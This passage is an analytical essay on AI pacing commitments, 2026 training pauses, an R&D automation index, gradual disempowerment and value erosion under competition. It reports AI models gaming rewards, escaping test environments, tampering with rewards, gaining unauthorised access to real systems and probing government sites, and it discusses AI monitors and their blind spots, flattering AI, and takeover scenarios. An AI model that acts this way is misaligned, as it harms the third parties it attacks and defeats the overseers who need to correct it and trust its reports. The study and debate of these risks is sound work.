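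Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. Some now regard safety commitments from AI companies as worthless, which goes too far, since by Anthropic's account the old policy made it develop better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable burden. The company kept its promise while doing so was manageable, then withdrew the part it expected to become too burdensome. Anthropic says in the new policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". Its managers gave up the pledge because of what they thought competition would do, which shows that fear of rivals can change a company's rules before any rival has forced it to.

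### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but in April it added a sentence to the policy to make clear that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit. Within months it had paused several times.

Anthropic had already thrown away three days of training on a model called Claude Mythos Preview in February, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had learned to game its rewards, for instance by adding too many disclaimers to score well for honesty. In April the company froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These are the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards during training, and Anthropic was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze it found problems with more than 10 per cent of those in use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability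 and privacy, and stopped work on most new features.

These problems show how speed can weaken safety without anyone choosing to be careless. A company that makes twice as many training tasks needs roughly twice as many people to judge the doubtful ones. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. To find out how tasks that models can cheat on affect a model, it trained one on 80 of them. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad in the same simulations, but at the end of July the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

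After Claude took unauthorized actions, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, along with some of its tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and better isolate its test environments. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August. By then, OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI kept many workloads involving Astra, its most capable model line, on hold for longer, until they met stricter security requirements.

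So companies can stop despite competition, at least for a few weeks. But a short stop needn't set a company back much. One that is six months ahead and pauses for a fortnight loses about a twelfth of its lead. Both companies also had selfish reasons to stop, since an AI that breaks into other firms' computers can bring lawsuits and frighten customers. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about what either company would do if caution meant falling behind for good.

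OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Later that month it paused training of its latest models again after further incidents, and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), says the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

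Shelving a finished model is a more serious sacrifice than a two-week pause, because the company gives up sales and leaves an opening for its rivals. The decision is the best evidence from 2026 that a leading developer will hold back a product over a control problem. It also fits Boudry and Friederich's point that competition can favour safety, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the company could hold the model back only because tests had caught the problem, which doesn't always happen. Anthropic admitted that its own checks before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as its models later showed.

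By early October, OpenAI had gone back to stricter measures twice after resuming work. Neither company had stopped competing. These events don't show that a developer can hold back for years while its rivals advance, which people who want to control the whole process would need.

### Slowing down together

Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, where managers put safety before speed, and pacing across the field, which requires companies and governments to coordinate. In June 2026 it had already called for a way, verifiable by outsiders, to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company thought a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in the lead.

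The summer's pauses illustrate why verification matters, since a pause gives rivals no reason to slow down if they don't know about it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's pauses probably overlapped, which should have reduced the competitive disadvantage to each company. But Anthropic disclosed its pause only when most of the training was running again, so OpenAI is unlikely to have taken it into account.

Employees have also pressed for coordination. Many at Anthropic, and some of its senior leaders, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking for more coordination. On 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else.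 It plans to give the evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

Ghaffary also describes the replies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

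Amodei's proposals fit the problem better than one company's promise does, because they address the fear of being overtaken. But evaluators inside a company can only report that it is going too fast, so someone else has to be able to slow it down. Competitors who agree to develop products more slowly may also break antitrust law, which is presumably why Anthropic asks for a "lawful" mechanism. A deal among American companies would also leave out Chinese developers, who would gain from any delay unless their government joined in.

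On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes a voluntary agreement under which the companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Six rivals signing the same document is some progress, and auditors could eventually supply the evidence that conditional promises like Anthropic's depend on. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and internal controls don't limit how fast a company develops its next model. The ban on CFCs restricted trade with countries that didn't join, but the accord has no equivalent for companies that sign and then ignore it or for those that never signed.

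By early October 2026, joint steering of AI had therefore not got much further than public agreement that some was needed. This was more than existed a year earlier, but none of these parties could yet choose a slower pace and make it last, so they did not control the process.

### Who does the research

While companies argued about the pace, they were handing more of their research to AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of this, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. By this measure, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The August figure was the latest as of early October, though Anthropic plans to publish new ones regularly.

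Anthropic judged whether AI "led" the work using a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level that counts as leading, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

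*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels.

So Anthropic used its own models and records to rate its models' work. This didn't necessarily inflate the figure, but it makes the figure hard to trust. If agents leave fuller written records than people do, for example, a sample of records would contain too much of their work. Earlier evidence had other weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a survey about how people used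 the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. The new index uses far more tasks, but it relies on Claude's opinions instead of people's. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that what outsiders know about this subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

The speed of the rise is also easy to misread. The 26 per cent includes only tasks that have reached AL4, so one modest improvement in Claude could move many similar tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once. The next improvement might move fewer, or more.

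AI leading a quarter of the work doesn't mean that research goes a quarter faster. If AI did a fraction p of the work s times faster and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. With p at 0.26, even instant work by AI would make the whole only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to check the results. The Next Web reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. METR criticised the February report for overlooking that AI might speed up research a great deal before automating all of it, and the index doesn't show whether this is happening.

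Anthropic's figures on supervision may matter more than the headline number. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most heavily used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in a month. Another automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review, of which about 50 reached a person. Humans set tasks and looked at the worst cases, but AI systems did most of the monitoring. If the monitors share a blind spot with the agents, reviewing 50 transcripts a week is unlikely to reveal it.

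The index also doesn't measure decisions separately from work. Suppose Claude ran every experiment at Anthropic, but ten people chose what to reward in training the next model. The index would be very high, yet those ten people would have a large say in what the next model was like. If Claude ran only a tenth of the experiments but also chose the rewards, the index would be low and people would have less say. In the first case, though, the ten people would be relying on experiments that Claude had designed, run and summarised, so how much control their choice gave them would depend on whether Claude was trying to tell them the truth.

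## Whether people can lose influence when every AI system obeys

Suppose Claude always told those ten people the truth, and every other AI system also did what its principal wanted. People in general could still lose most of their influence over the world they live in. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this might come about without any AI seizing power. Their argument doesn't require AI systems to copy themselves or evolve either. It requires only that AI does people's work better or more cheaply than people do. It goes roughly like this:

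1. Companies and governments serve people partly because people can control them, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy.
2. They also serve people because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. As AI takes over this work, they stop needing people.
4. Votes and purchases then count for less, because much of their force came from that need.
5. Companies and governments already do some things that most people don't want, and AI makes them better at doing those things.
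6. Losses of influence in the economy, in culture and in politics make one another worse, until people can no longer reverse them.

The last step matters because people can lose influence and later regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. The people of an occupied country have lost most of their influence, but their grandchildren may be able to vote. The paper also notes that depending on AI need not lead to disempowerment. People depend on sewers, for example, without being disempowered.

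### A government that doesn't need taxpayers

The argument is easiest to follow for governments. Many rich countries get roughly half their government revenue from taxes on wages. Their ministers have a reason to want people healthy and educated, whether or not they care about their citizens, because sick people pay less tax. Governments also need clerks, teachers and police officers, any of whom can refuse to work.

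AI companies then take over most of the country's jobs. The government taxes their profits instead of wages, and its revenue rises so much that it can pay every citizen a generous allowance. At first hardly anyone has reason to complain. But a new school no longer brings the government any money, while a new power station for data centres pays for itself in three years. One dry summer there isn't enough water for both a data centre and the town next to it. The finance minister's AI correctly reports that closing the data centre would cost the treasury far more than it would lose if everyone left the town. The minister saves the town anyway. Ten years later the whole budget, including the allowance, depends on data centres, and when her successor faces the same choice, he keeps the data centre open.

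The townspeople can't do much about it. They can't usefully strike, because they don't have jobs. They can vote for the opposition, which promises to save the town, but when it wins, it faces the same budget constraints. If it taxes or restricts the companies too heavily, they will move their data centres to a neighbouring country. Voters can still replace the minister, but their choice has less and less effect on what the government can afford to do.

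Governments have also needed people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power, and a commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days. A government with AI soldiers that do whatever it wants doesn't have to worry about refusals, so alignment in the narrow sense makes this part of the problem worse. Developers could train the soldiers to refuse unlawful orders, but somebody would have to decide which orders are unlawful, and the government will want to decide that itself.

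Some governments already get most of their revenue from something other than their people's work. Oil funds most of Kuwait's government, and citizens pay no income tax. The emir dissolved the elected parliament in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Norway also has a lot of oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax. The comparison suggests that good institutions can survive a large income from oil, but it doesn't show whether they could survive if nobody's work mattered. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment*, a LessWrong forum post about the longer version of the paper, mentions its use of such states but wishes it had offered more concrete scenarios and evidence.

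Pensioners are a harder case for Kulveit and colleagues. They do little paid work and cost the state a lot, yet democratic governments are often afraid to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Votes evidently give people some influence even when the state doesn't need their work. But pensioners live among people whose work the state still needs, many of whom are their children or expect to draw a pension themselves. There has not yet been a democracy in which almost everyone does little paid work and costs the state a lot.

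### How one loss leads to another

Companies cater to people because people have money to spend, and most people get it from wages. If wages disappear, a company will cater to ordinary customers only for what they can spend from their allowances, and it may earn more by doing business with other automated companies.

Culture could change in a similar way. Until now, a culture that made its members unable to work would soon have been in trouble, so cultures stayed within limits that kept people alive and productive. Once AI does the work, a set of ideas can prosper even if it is bad for people. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the effects of advanced AI, is mostly critical of the argument, but he thinks this is a great point. Having AI do the work would therefore remove one check on the cultural drift Hanson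 describes.

These changes can reinforce one another. People with less money find it harder to support newspapers and political parties. People who get their news from AI systems meant to hold their attention may not notice what the government is doing. A government that nobody is watching has less reason to keep paying the allowance.

How far this goes depends on how strongly each loss affects the others. Suppose that for every point of economic influence people lose, they also lose *a* points of political influence, and that for every point of political influence they lose, they lose *b* points of economic influence. An initial economic loss of L then grows to

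L/(1 − ab)

as long as ab is less than one. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, an initial loss of 10 points ends at about 13. If both are 0.9, it ends at about 53. If ab is one or more, the loss continues until people have no influence left. So the fact that the domains affect one another doesn't by itself make the loss total or irreversible. That requires the effects to be strong.

Nobody knows what *a* and *b* are, because nobody has worked out how to measure influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human agency as a number from 0 to 1, but only as a conceptual shorthand, and the number doesn't show how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could mean that everyone has lost half their influence or that half the people have lost all of theirs. Statisticians could more easily track how much states need people, for example by publishing the share of tax revenue that comes from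 wages. But that would measure the argument's proposed cause rather than its effect, and Norway shows that the cause can be present without the effect.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told a similar story four years earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies buy software that does managers' work, and those that don't buy it fall behind. Then software replaces the engineers. The automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade with one another until together they can make nearly anything without outside help. Critch calls them the "production web".

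People get wonderful goods at very low prices. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and lawyers struggle to bring a case against them because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, who are delighted. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just keeping it happy. By the time everyone agrees something has gone wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for their basic needs. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but the companies don't, and humanity dies out.

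Critch then retells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or stop mattering. In a much faster version, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency are building 100,000 free houses a day by the end of the first year.

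He calls a process like this robust and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Different people walk in front at different times, but the group still gets to the restaurant. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member to leave it. Competition has a similar effect in the production web, where a company that automates too slowly either catches up or loses its place to another. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company might not be enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure. He thinks some of these processes can be good. For example, competition between private regulators might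 help regulation keep up with AI.

Critch's argument requires a process that continues even though everyone in it would rather avoid the outcome. The restaurant example doesn't show this, because the group's members want dinner and would stop if they learned that the restaurant was on fire. Competition can produce such a process, but how reliably it does so depends on how much participants lose by dropping out. One reader, who calls Critch's post one of the most important on the subject, still doubts that competition is as efficient as it is in the stories, since big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against automation.

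Christiano raised a different objection in the comments, that the AI systems in the story were simply misaligned. He asked why shareholders would stop getting anything out of a company whose AI does what they want. In his view, an aligned AI chief executive would tell the board where things were heading, and if oxygen were running short, it would put some effort into securing it.

Critch replied that the board had told the AI to check in less often because the meetings slowed the company down. The AI might even have warned the board that its decisions would drift from what the board wanted, and the board told it to go ahead anyway, while wishing that every other board would stop doing the same. Critch also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing, because very small imperfections can add up. If each of a million decisions has a 99.99 per cent chance of being what the board would have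 wanted, the chance that all of them are is practically zero. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps you happy with each decision while moving further from what you really want is a central example of misalignment.

Christiano is right about the story as Critch first told it. According to the post, the companies' real objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that somebody tuned for good business results early in the boom. Those objectives aren't the wishes of any shareholder. But the board that gives up its meetings is a better example. It wants to keep up with its rivals and also wants them to slow down. Its AI can deliver only the first because it doesn't control the rivals, so failing to deliver the second doesn't make it misaligned.

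Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that such a race between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century, and at most a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power. These were personal judgements, and he said both estimates had come down a good deal over the previous three years.

### Advisers that tell the truth

Carl Shulman, another researcher who joined the discussion, thought aligned AI would prevent nearly all such disasters. A few governments have the power to stop the companies in the story, and they already regulate companies for much less serious reasons. Honest and very capable AI advisers would tell these governments' leaders that unrestrained competition was going to kill everyone, including them. Leaders have so far avoided nuclear war, and Shulman thought this was a better comparison than climate change because the danger would be to the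 leaders themselves and soon.

Davidson makes much the same point about the people who run the leading states and AI companies. There are only dozens of them, and they could have truthful assistants if they wanted. He finds it hard to see how they would compete so fiercely that they all lost control if they knew what was coming. He thinks they are probably in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can be stable.

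In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Suppose two governments can either keep people in command of their armies, which makes the armies slower, or hand command to AI. If both keep people in command, each gets a payoff of 3. If both hand over command, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An honest adviser to either government, asked about a single decision, has to recommend handing over command, since 5 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. The advice is correct, but if both governments follow it, each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had kept people in command.

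The advice can change if the governments face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each government holds back for as long as the other does, and hands over command for good once the other has. Let δ be the weight a government gives to each round compared with the one before it. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), and handing over command now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good whenever δ is 0.5 or more, so honest advisers could recommend it to any government that cares enough about the future.

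This works only if a government that has been betrayed can still respond. If handing over command first gives a country a permanent lead, the other side can't respond, and the honest advice is again bad for both. This also works better when there are few parties and they can see what the others are doing. The dozens of people Davidson has in mind might manage it. The residents who sent the planning office forty thousand objections couldn't negotiate with each other individually, but their assistants could all suggest asking the council to limit objections, because the council can bind everyone.

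Honest advisers can also be wrong. Another participant in the discussion imagined military AI systems that sincerely recommend threatening automatic retaliation and persuade their governments that this is safe. They are mistaken, and the resulting war moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that governments would irrevocably trust AI with their weapons if it was so bad at forecasting. He may be right, but governments have sometimes trusted general staffs whose forecasts were bad.

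People may also not want honest advisers. Davidson gives the best version of this reply when he tries to make the argument as strong as possible. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their models for different customers. People gain an advantage over their neighbours by using AI that wastes resources on worthless projects of its own, so they come to believe that the waste is fine. They prefer assistants that play down the danger. Some companies still sell truthful AI, but most people dismiss its warnings as an attack on them. After GPT-4o, it isn't far-fetched that customers might prefer AI that flatters them. However, the AI systems in this version pursue aims that their owners don't share, so it isn't quite a world in which every AI obeys.

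In notes he calls very rough, Davidson guesses that outcomes in which everybody loses power, even though developers have solved alignment, are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He gives a good reason for this ranking, which is that it is harder to explain how a small, well-informed group loses power than how everyone else does.

He also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions over to aligned AI, which might be wiser and less selfish than we are. Whether people lose influence by handing over decisions depends on whether they can take them back. A patient who lets a surgeon operate, for example, still has influence if she can choose a different surgeon next time.

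In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one reader calls current technical plans "necessary but not sufficient", and another answers that corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off, bears on exactly this kind of disempowerment. But being able to switch an AI off doesn't guarantee that people can manage without it. A company that dismissed its accountants ten years ago can turn off its AI accountant at any time, but it would then have nobody to do its accounts.

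### Owning the machines

Even if nobody needs people's work, some people will own the data centres and the companies. Davidson argues that if neither people nor AI systems earn wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. AI could invest it for them. Because AI systems are easy to copy, competition might push any wages they did earn down to the cost of running them. Governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50 per cent. People would also keep some control of culture, because they would have the money to pay for songs, even if AI wrote most of them.

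This is little comfort to most households, which own hardly any shares. Davidson agrees that his argument points towards a few people holding most of the wealth, but he treats this as concentration of power, a different danger from everyone being disempowered. The distinction is real, but it may matter little to a family with no property and no job.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks even the owners are less safe than they look. He compares them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new source of wealth. Some did very well, and the Duke of Westminster's family still owns much of Mayfair. But in 1911 Parliament took away the House of Lords' power to veto most laws. Aristocrats lost political influence without anyone confiscating their estates, because land had become a smaller part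 of the economy.

If existing owners' investments grow by 5 per cent a year while the economy grows by 10 per cent, then after fifty years their share of the economy will have fallen to about a tenth of what it was. This could easily happen if the most profitable new companies don't sell shares to the public, because ordinary investment funds couldn't keep up. But somebody has to own the rest, and if other people do, power has moved from some people to others, as it did from the landowners. For humanity as a whole to lose power, either AI systems would have to own property themselves, or owning something would have to stop giving people any say over it.

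Davidson doesn't see why competition would lead to AI systems owning property, since a person can compete just as well by letting an AI make money for them without supervision. This seems right if the AI obeys. The more serious possibility is that people keep their property but lose the control that comes with owning it. Owning a company means that courts and police will back you if its managers ignore you. A government whose own AI systems can build whatever it wants no longer needs rich people's investment, so it has less reason to back them. Owners would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the state, as the ten million citizens already did.

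None of this makes human extinction likely by itself. A world of obedient AI and a few very rich people could be unjust without humans dying out. Mowshowitz thinks humans probably wouldn't survive for long once AI systems controlled the future and a growing share of its resources, but that claim is about worlds where AI holds the resources for itself.

### Acting in time

People can vote, protest and strike long before AI has taken every job. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave this out. He examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He says both describe feedback that makes things worse but don't allow for feedback that slows the process. In both scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without serious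 opposition, which would be unusual.

Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Their decision depends on what they believe. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and all withdraw their money at once. Similarly, the expectation of advanced AI could split society or set off a revolt before the AI exists. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

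His point changes the earlier calculation, because *a* is negative if people who lose their jobs organise and gain political influence. With *a* at −0.5 and *b* at 0.5, an initial loss of 10 points shrinks to 8 instead of growing to 13. Scenarios based on a positive *a* therefore presuppose much of their conclusion. But Jedlička doesn't show that *a* is negative. He thinks the future could branch, reverse or change abruptly, and an uprising that a government puts down with AI police would also count as an abrupt change.

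Davidson also thinks gradual disempowerment would give people time to respond. They could watch it happening, understand it much better than we do now, and use AI to help, whereas a planned takeover might not become obvious until it was too late to resist. He concludes that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

Waiting is risky because people usually notice a change like this through the harm it does, and the harm comes late. In the country of data centres, acting would have cost least while the allowance was generous and hardly anyone complained. Suppose that going back would cost 1 per cent of national income at first, that the cost doubles every three years, and that voters would never accept more than 10 per cent. They would have about ten years to act. If they need twelve to notice the problem and agree on what to do, they will be too late, even though the change was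 gradual. Early farmers had far longer, and they still reached a point where the village couldn't return to hunting.

So there is a good case for taking some measures early, while they are still easy. A government could make sure it can still run its courts, army and tax office without AI, much as hospitals keep backup generators. It could also give citizens shares in AI companies before those companies became powerful enough to prevent it. A government could do either without having solved gradual disempowerment or being very certain that the problem is real.

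### When no AI has failed

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, shared Christiano's suspicion of the production web story because the companies' software didn't seem to her to be aligned with its owners. Her objection rests on a tempting general principle that if an outcome is terrible for everyone, some AI must have failed the person it was working for.

The principle is false. Suppose a thousand companies can each replace their staff with AI. Each company that does so gains 10, but its former staff then buy less, which costs each of the thousand companies 0.05. Replacing staff therefore leaves a company 9.95 better off, whatever the others do, and an aligned adviser will say so. If all the companies follow this advice, each gains 10, loses 50, and ends up 40 worse off than before, even though every adviser was honest, competent and obedient.

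Kosoy accepted that AI systems working for different users could harm one another's users in this way. But she replied that aligned AI systems could design AI that cooperates better, so solving alignment might lead to a solution for the remaining problems. Good advisers would tell the thousand companies to agree on a limit. But the companies would still need a way to enforce it and somebody willing to take on the burden of enforcement, and an adviser's loyalty alone can't supply either. Calling the advisers misaligned in the broad sense of the word wouldn't help the companies either.

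The whole argument therefore depends on the premise that every AI system can obey its principal without the principals together controlling the process. This premise holds however obedient the systems become. But it shows only that people could lose control this way, not that they will, because principals who can make binding agreements may avoid it. The few dozen people at the top of the leading states and companies are best placed to make such agreements. If they succeeded, they would control the process, and the evolution objection's claim that nobody can would be false. Whether the people of the town without water would be better off would depend on what those few dozen people wanted.

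## Whether good values can survive competition

Suppose those few dozen people wanted good things and paid for the town's water, the arts and the care of anyone who couldn't work. They couldn't spend that money on growth, so rivals who cared only about growth might slowly overtake them. Value erosion is the loss of what people care about because those who give it up outcompete those who keep it. It can happen without any AI disobeying or anyone changing their mind, if people with expensive values end up with less and less of the world.

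Whether human values can survive competition is a different question from whether human workers can. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, expects human workers to lose almost any contest with machines in the long run, but he distinguishes the work from the values it serves. If you hire a guard to watch over your children at night, the guard does the work, but it's done because you love your children. AI could likewise do all the work in service of human values, though holding those values might still put people at a competitive disadvantage.

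### Worth having but not useful

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic case for pessimism in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argued that evolution's good results so far are little evidence that it reliably leads somewhere good. Any creature able to think about its origins will find a history of success behind it, even if life on nearly every other planet died out early.

Bostrom's scenarios involve uploads, which are human minds scanned and run on a computer. In one of them, uploads find that buying mental skills is cheaper than keeping their own. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic, then hires a language program to put its thoughts into words, and finally pays another program to make its personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, fall behind. The result could be a rich and technically brilliant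 civilisation in which nothing is conscious. This bothers Bostrom because nobody would be there to enjoy it. He doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious machine matters as much as a conscious person.

In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull work. Humour, friendship, sport and art disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

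People spend a lot of time on such things today, but Bostrom thinks this may be temporary. Our desires evolved in conditions that no longer exist. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly anyone does. Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, and that depends on people wanting few children and on children taking years to grow up. Neither limit applies to uploads. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every week, there would be more than four quadrillion of them after a year, and no economy could grow fast enough to maintain their incomes, so they would have nothing to spare for fun.

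Bostrom doubts that much of value would survive as a way of showing off, though art and play might. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because a sick bird couldn't grow one, but direct checks could replace such signals. Banks already rely more on a customer's account statements than on his Rolex, and an auditor might one day be able to inspect a mind directly. Some displays, such as gang violence, also have no value in themselves.

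Bostrom claims only that we have no strong reason to rule out either scenario, which is hard to dispute. But both scenarios assume that consciousness and enjoyment make a mind less competitive. If no mind could do difficult research without being curious, for instance, competition would preserve curiosity, though only as much of it as helped a mind compete.

Bostrom gives several reasons why art might not survive even if people who value it can spend their own money on it. More productive rivals could steal from them, or get governments to pass laws that favour the rivals. Their descendants might care about other things. And if a million people want art to exist in the distant future, each may leave the others to pay for it. Even if they kept everything they already owned, their share of total wealth could shrink towards nothing. Bostrom counts this as a disaster too, because others would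 use up resources that could have supported good lives.

### The rats that gave up art

The blogger Scott Alexander applied the same idea to competition in general in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He used "Moloch", the name of an ancient god to whom people supposedly sacrificed children, for systems that nobody can leave even though everyone hates them. He took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

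In one of his examples, a few rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They breed until the island can't feed them all. Then a sect of rats gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Its members starve slightly less often than the other rats, and eventually no rat makes art. The population is as large and as hungry as before, but any rats who tried to revive art would die out.

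According to Alexander, spare resources, physical limits and coordination have protected people from the worst effects of competition, and technology weakens all of them. A mine owner has to let his workers sleep, for example, but can run a machine all night. This part of the argument is less certain than the rest, because technology can also help people coordinate.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, objects that such pessimism treats competition as practically perfect, so that anyone who can get ahead by giving something up must do so or lose. Real competition leaves a lot of slack. Kingdoms often stop expanding well before they collapse, and companies don't usually put poison in the coffee even when it would be cheaper. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that much of the pessimism would disappear if we assumed that people are 95 per cent selfish instead of 100 per cent.

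How much a little kindness helps depends on the case. In another of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. A filter costs its owner $300 a month and saves each farm, including the owner's, $1 a month in pollution. If a 95 per cent selfish owner values a neighbour's dollar at five cents, the filter is worth about $51 a month to him, so he still won't buy it. But he might well vote for a rule that made all thousand farms buy one, even if he were entirely selfish, since voting takes almost no effort and the rule would leave him $700 a month better off.

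That works because every owner gains from the rule. Carlsmith complains that Alexander's essay doesn't properly separate cases like this from a harder kind. In an arms race, both sides would usually prefer smaller arsenals, so they have something to agree on, and better technology may help them keep the agreement. In the harder kind, somebody gains an advantage by lacking your values and doesn't want to stop. An agreement can't fix that, because there is no alternative that both sides would prefer.

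### Growing first and paying later

Even then, good values may not be a handicap, because a patient group can compete as hard as anyone and use the resources it gains for what it cares about once the competition is over.

As an illustration, suppose that one group's resources grow by 10 per cent a year. Another group pays for its values as it goes along, so its resources grow by only 9 per cent. The slower group starts with a share *s* of everything. If the faster group grows at rate *g* and the slower one at rate *h*, they draw level after

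t = ln(s/(1 − s)) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + h))

years. With *s* at 0.99, this is about 500 years. After a thousand years the slower group has only about 1 per cent.

Now suppose that this group postpones spending on its values and grows at 10 per cent, like its rival. After 500 years it still has 99 per cent of all resources. If it then spends 1 per cent of the total on its values, it has 98 of the remaining 99 parts, almost the same share as before. So the outcome depends on whether acting on good values must slow growth or can be postponed.

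Whether good values survive also depends on how long the competition lasts and how much those values slow growth. If the competition ended after a hundred years, the group that accepted slower growth throughout would still have a share of about 97.5 per cent. If its values slowed its growth by only a tenth of a percentage point each year, its share would take about 5,000 years to fall to half.

Expansion into space is the clearest case for waiting to act on one's values. Suppose one civilisation wants to fill the galaxies with happy people and another only wants to spread. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe has to carry so much information about navigation and engineering that an instruction to create happy lives at the end might add only a billionth to the data and slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, the probe would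 fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, much less than it might lose by chance. These figures are guesses, but they could be wrong by a factor of a million without changing the result much.

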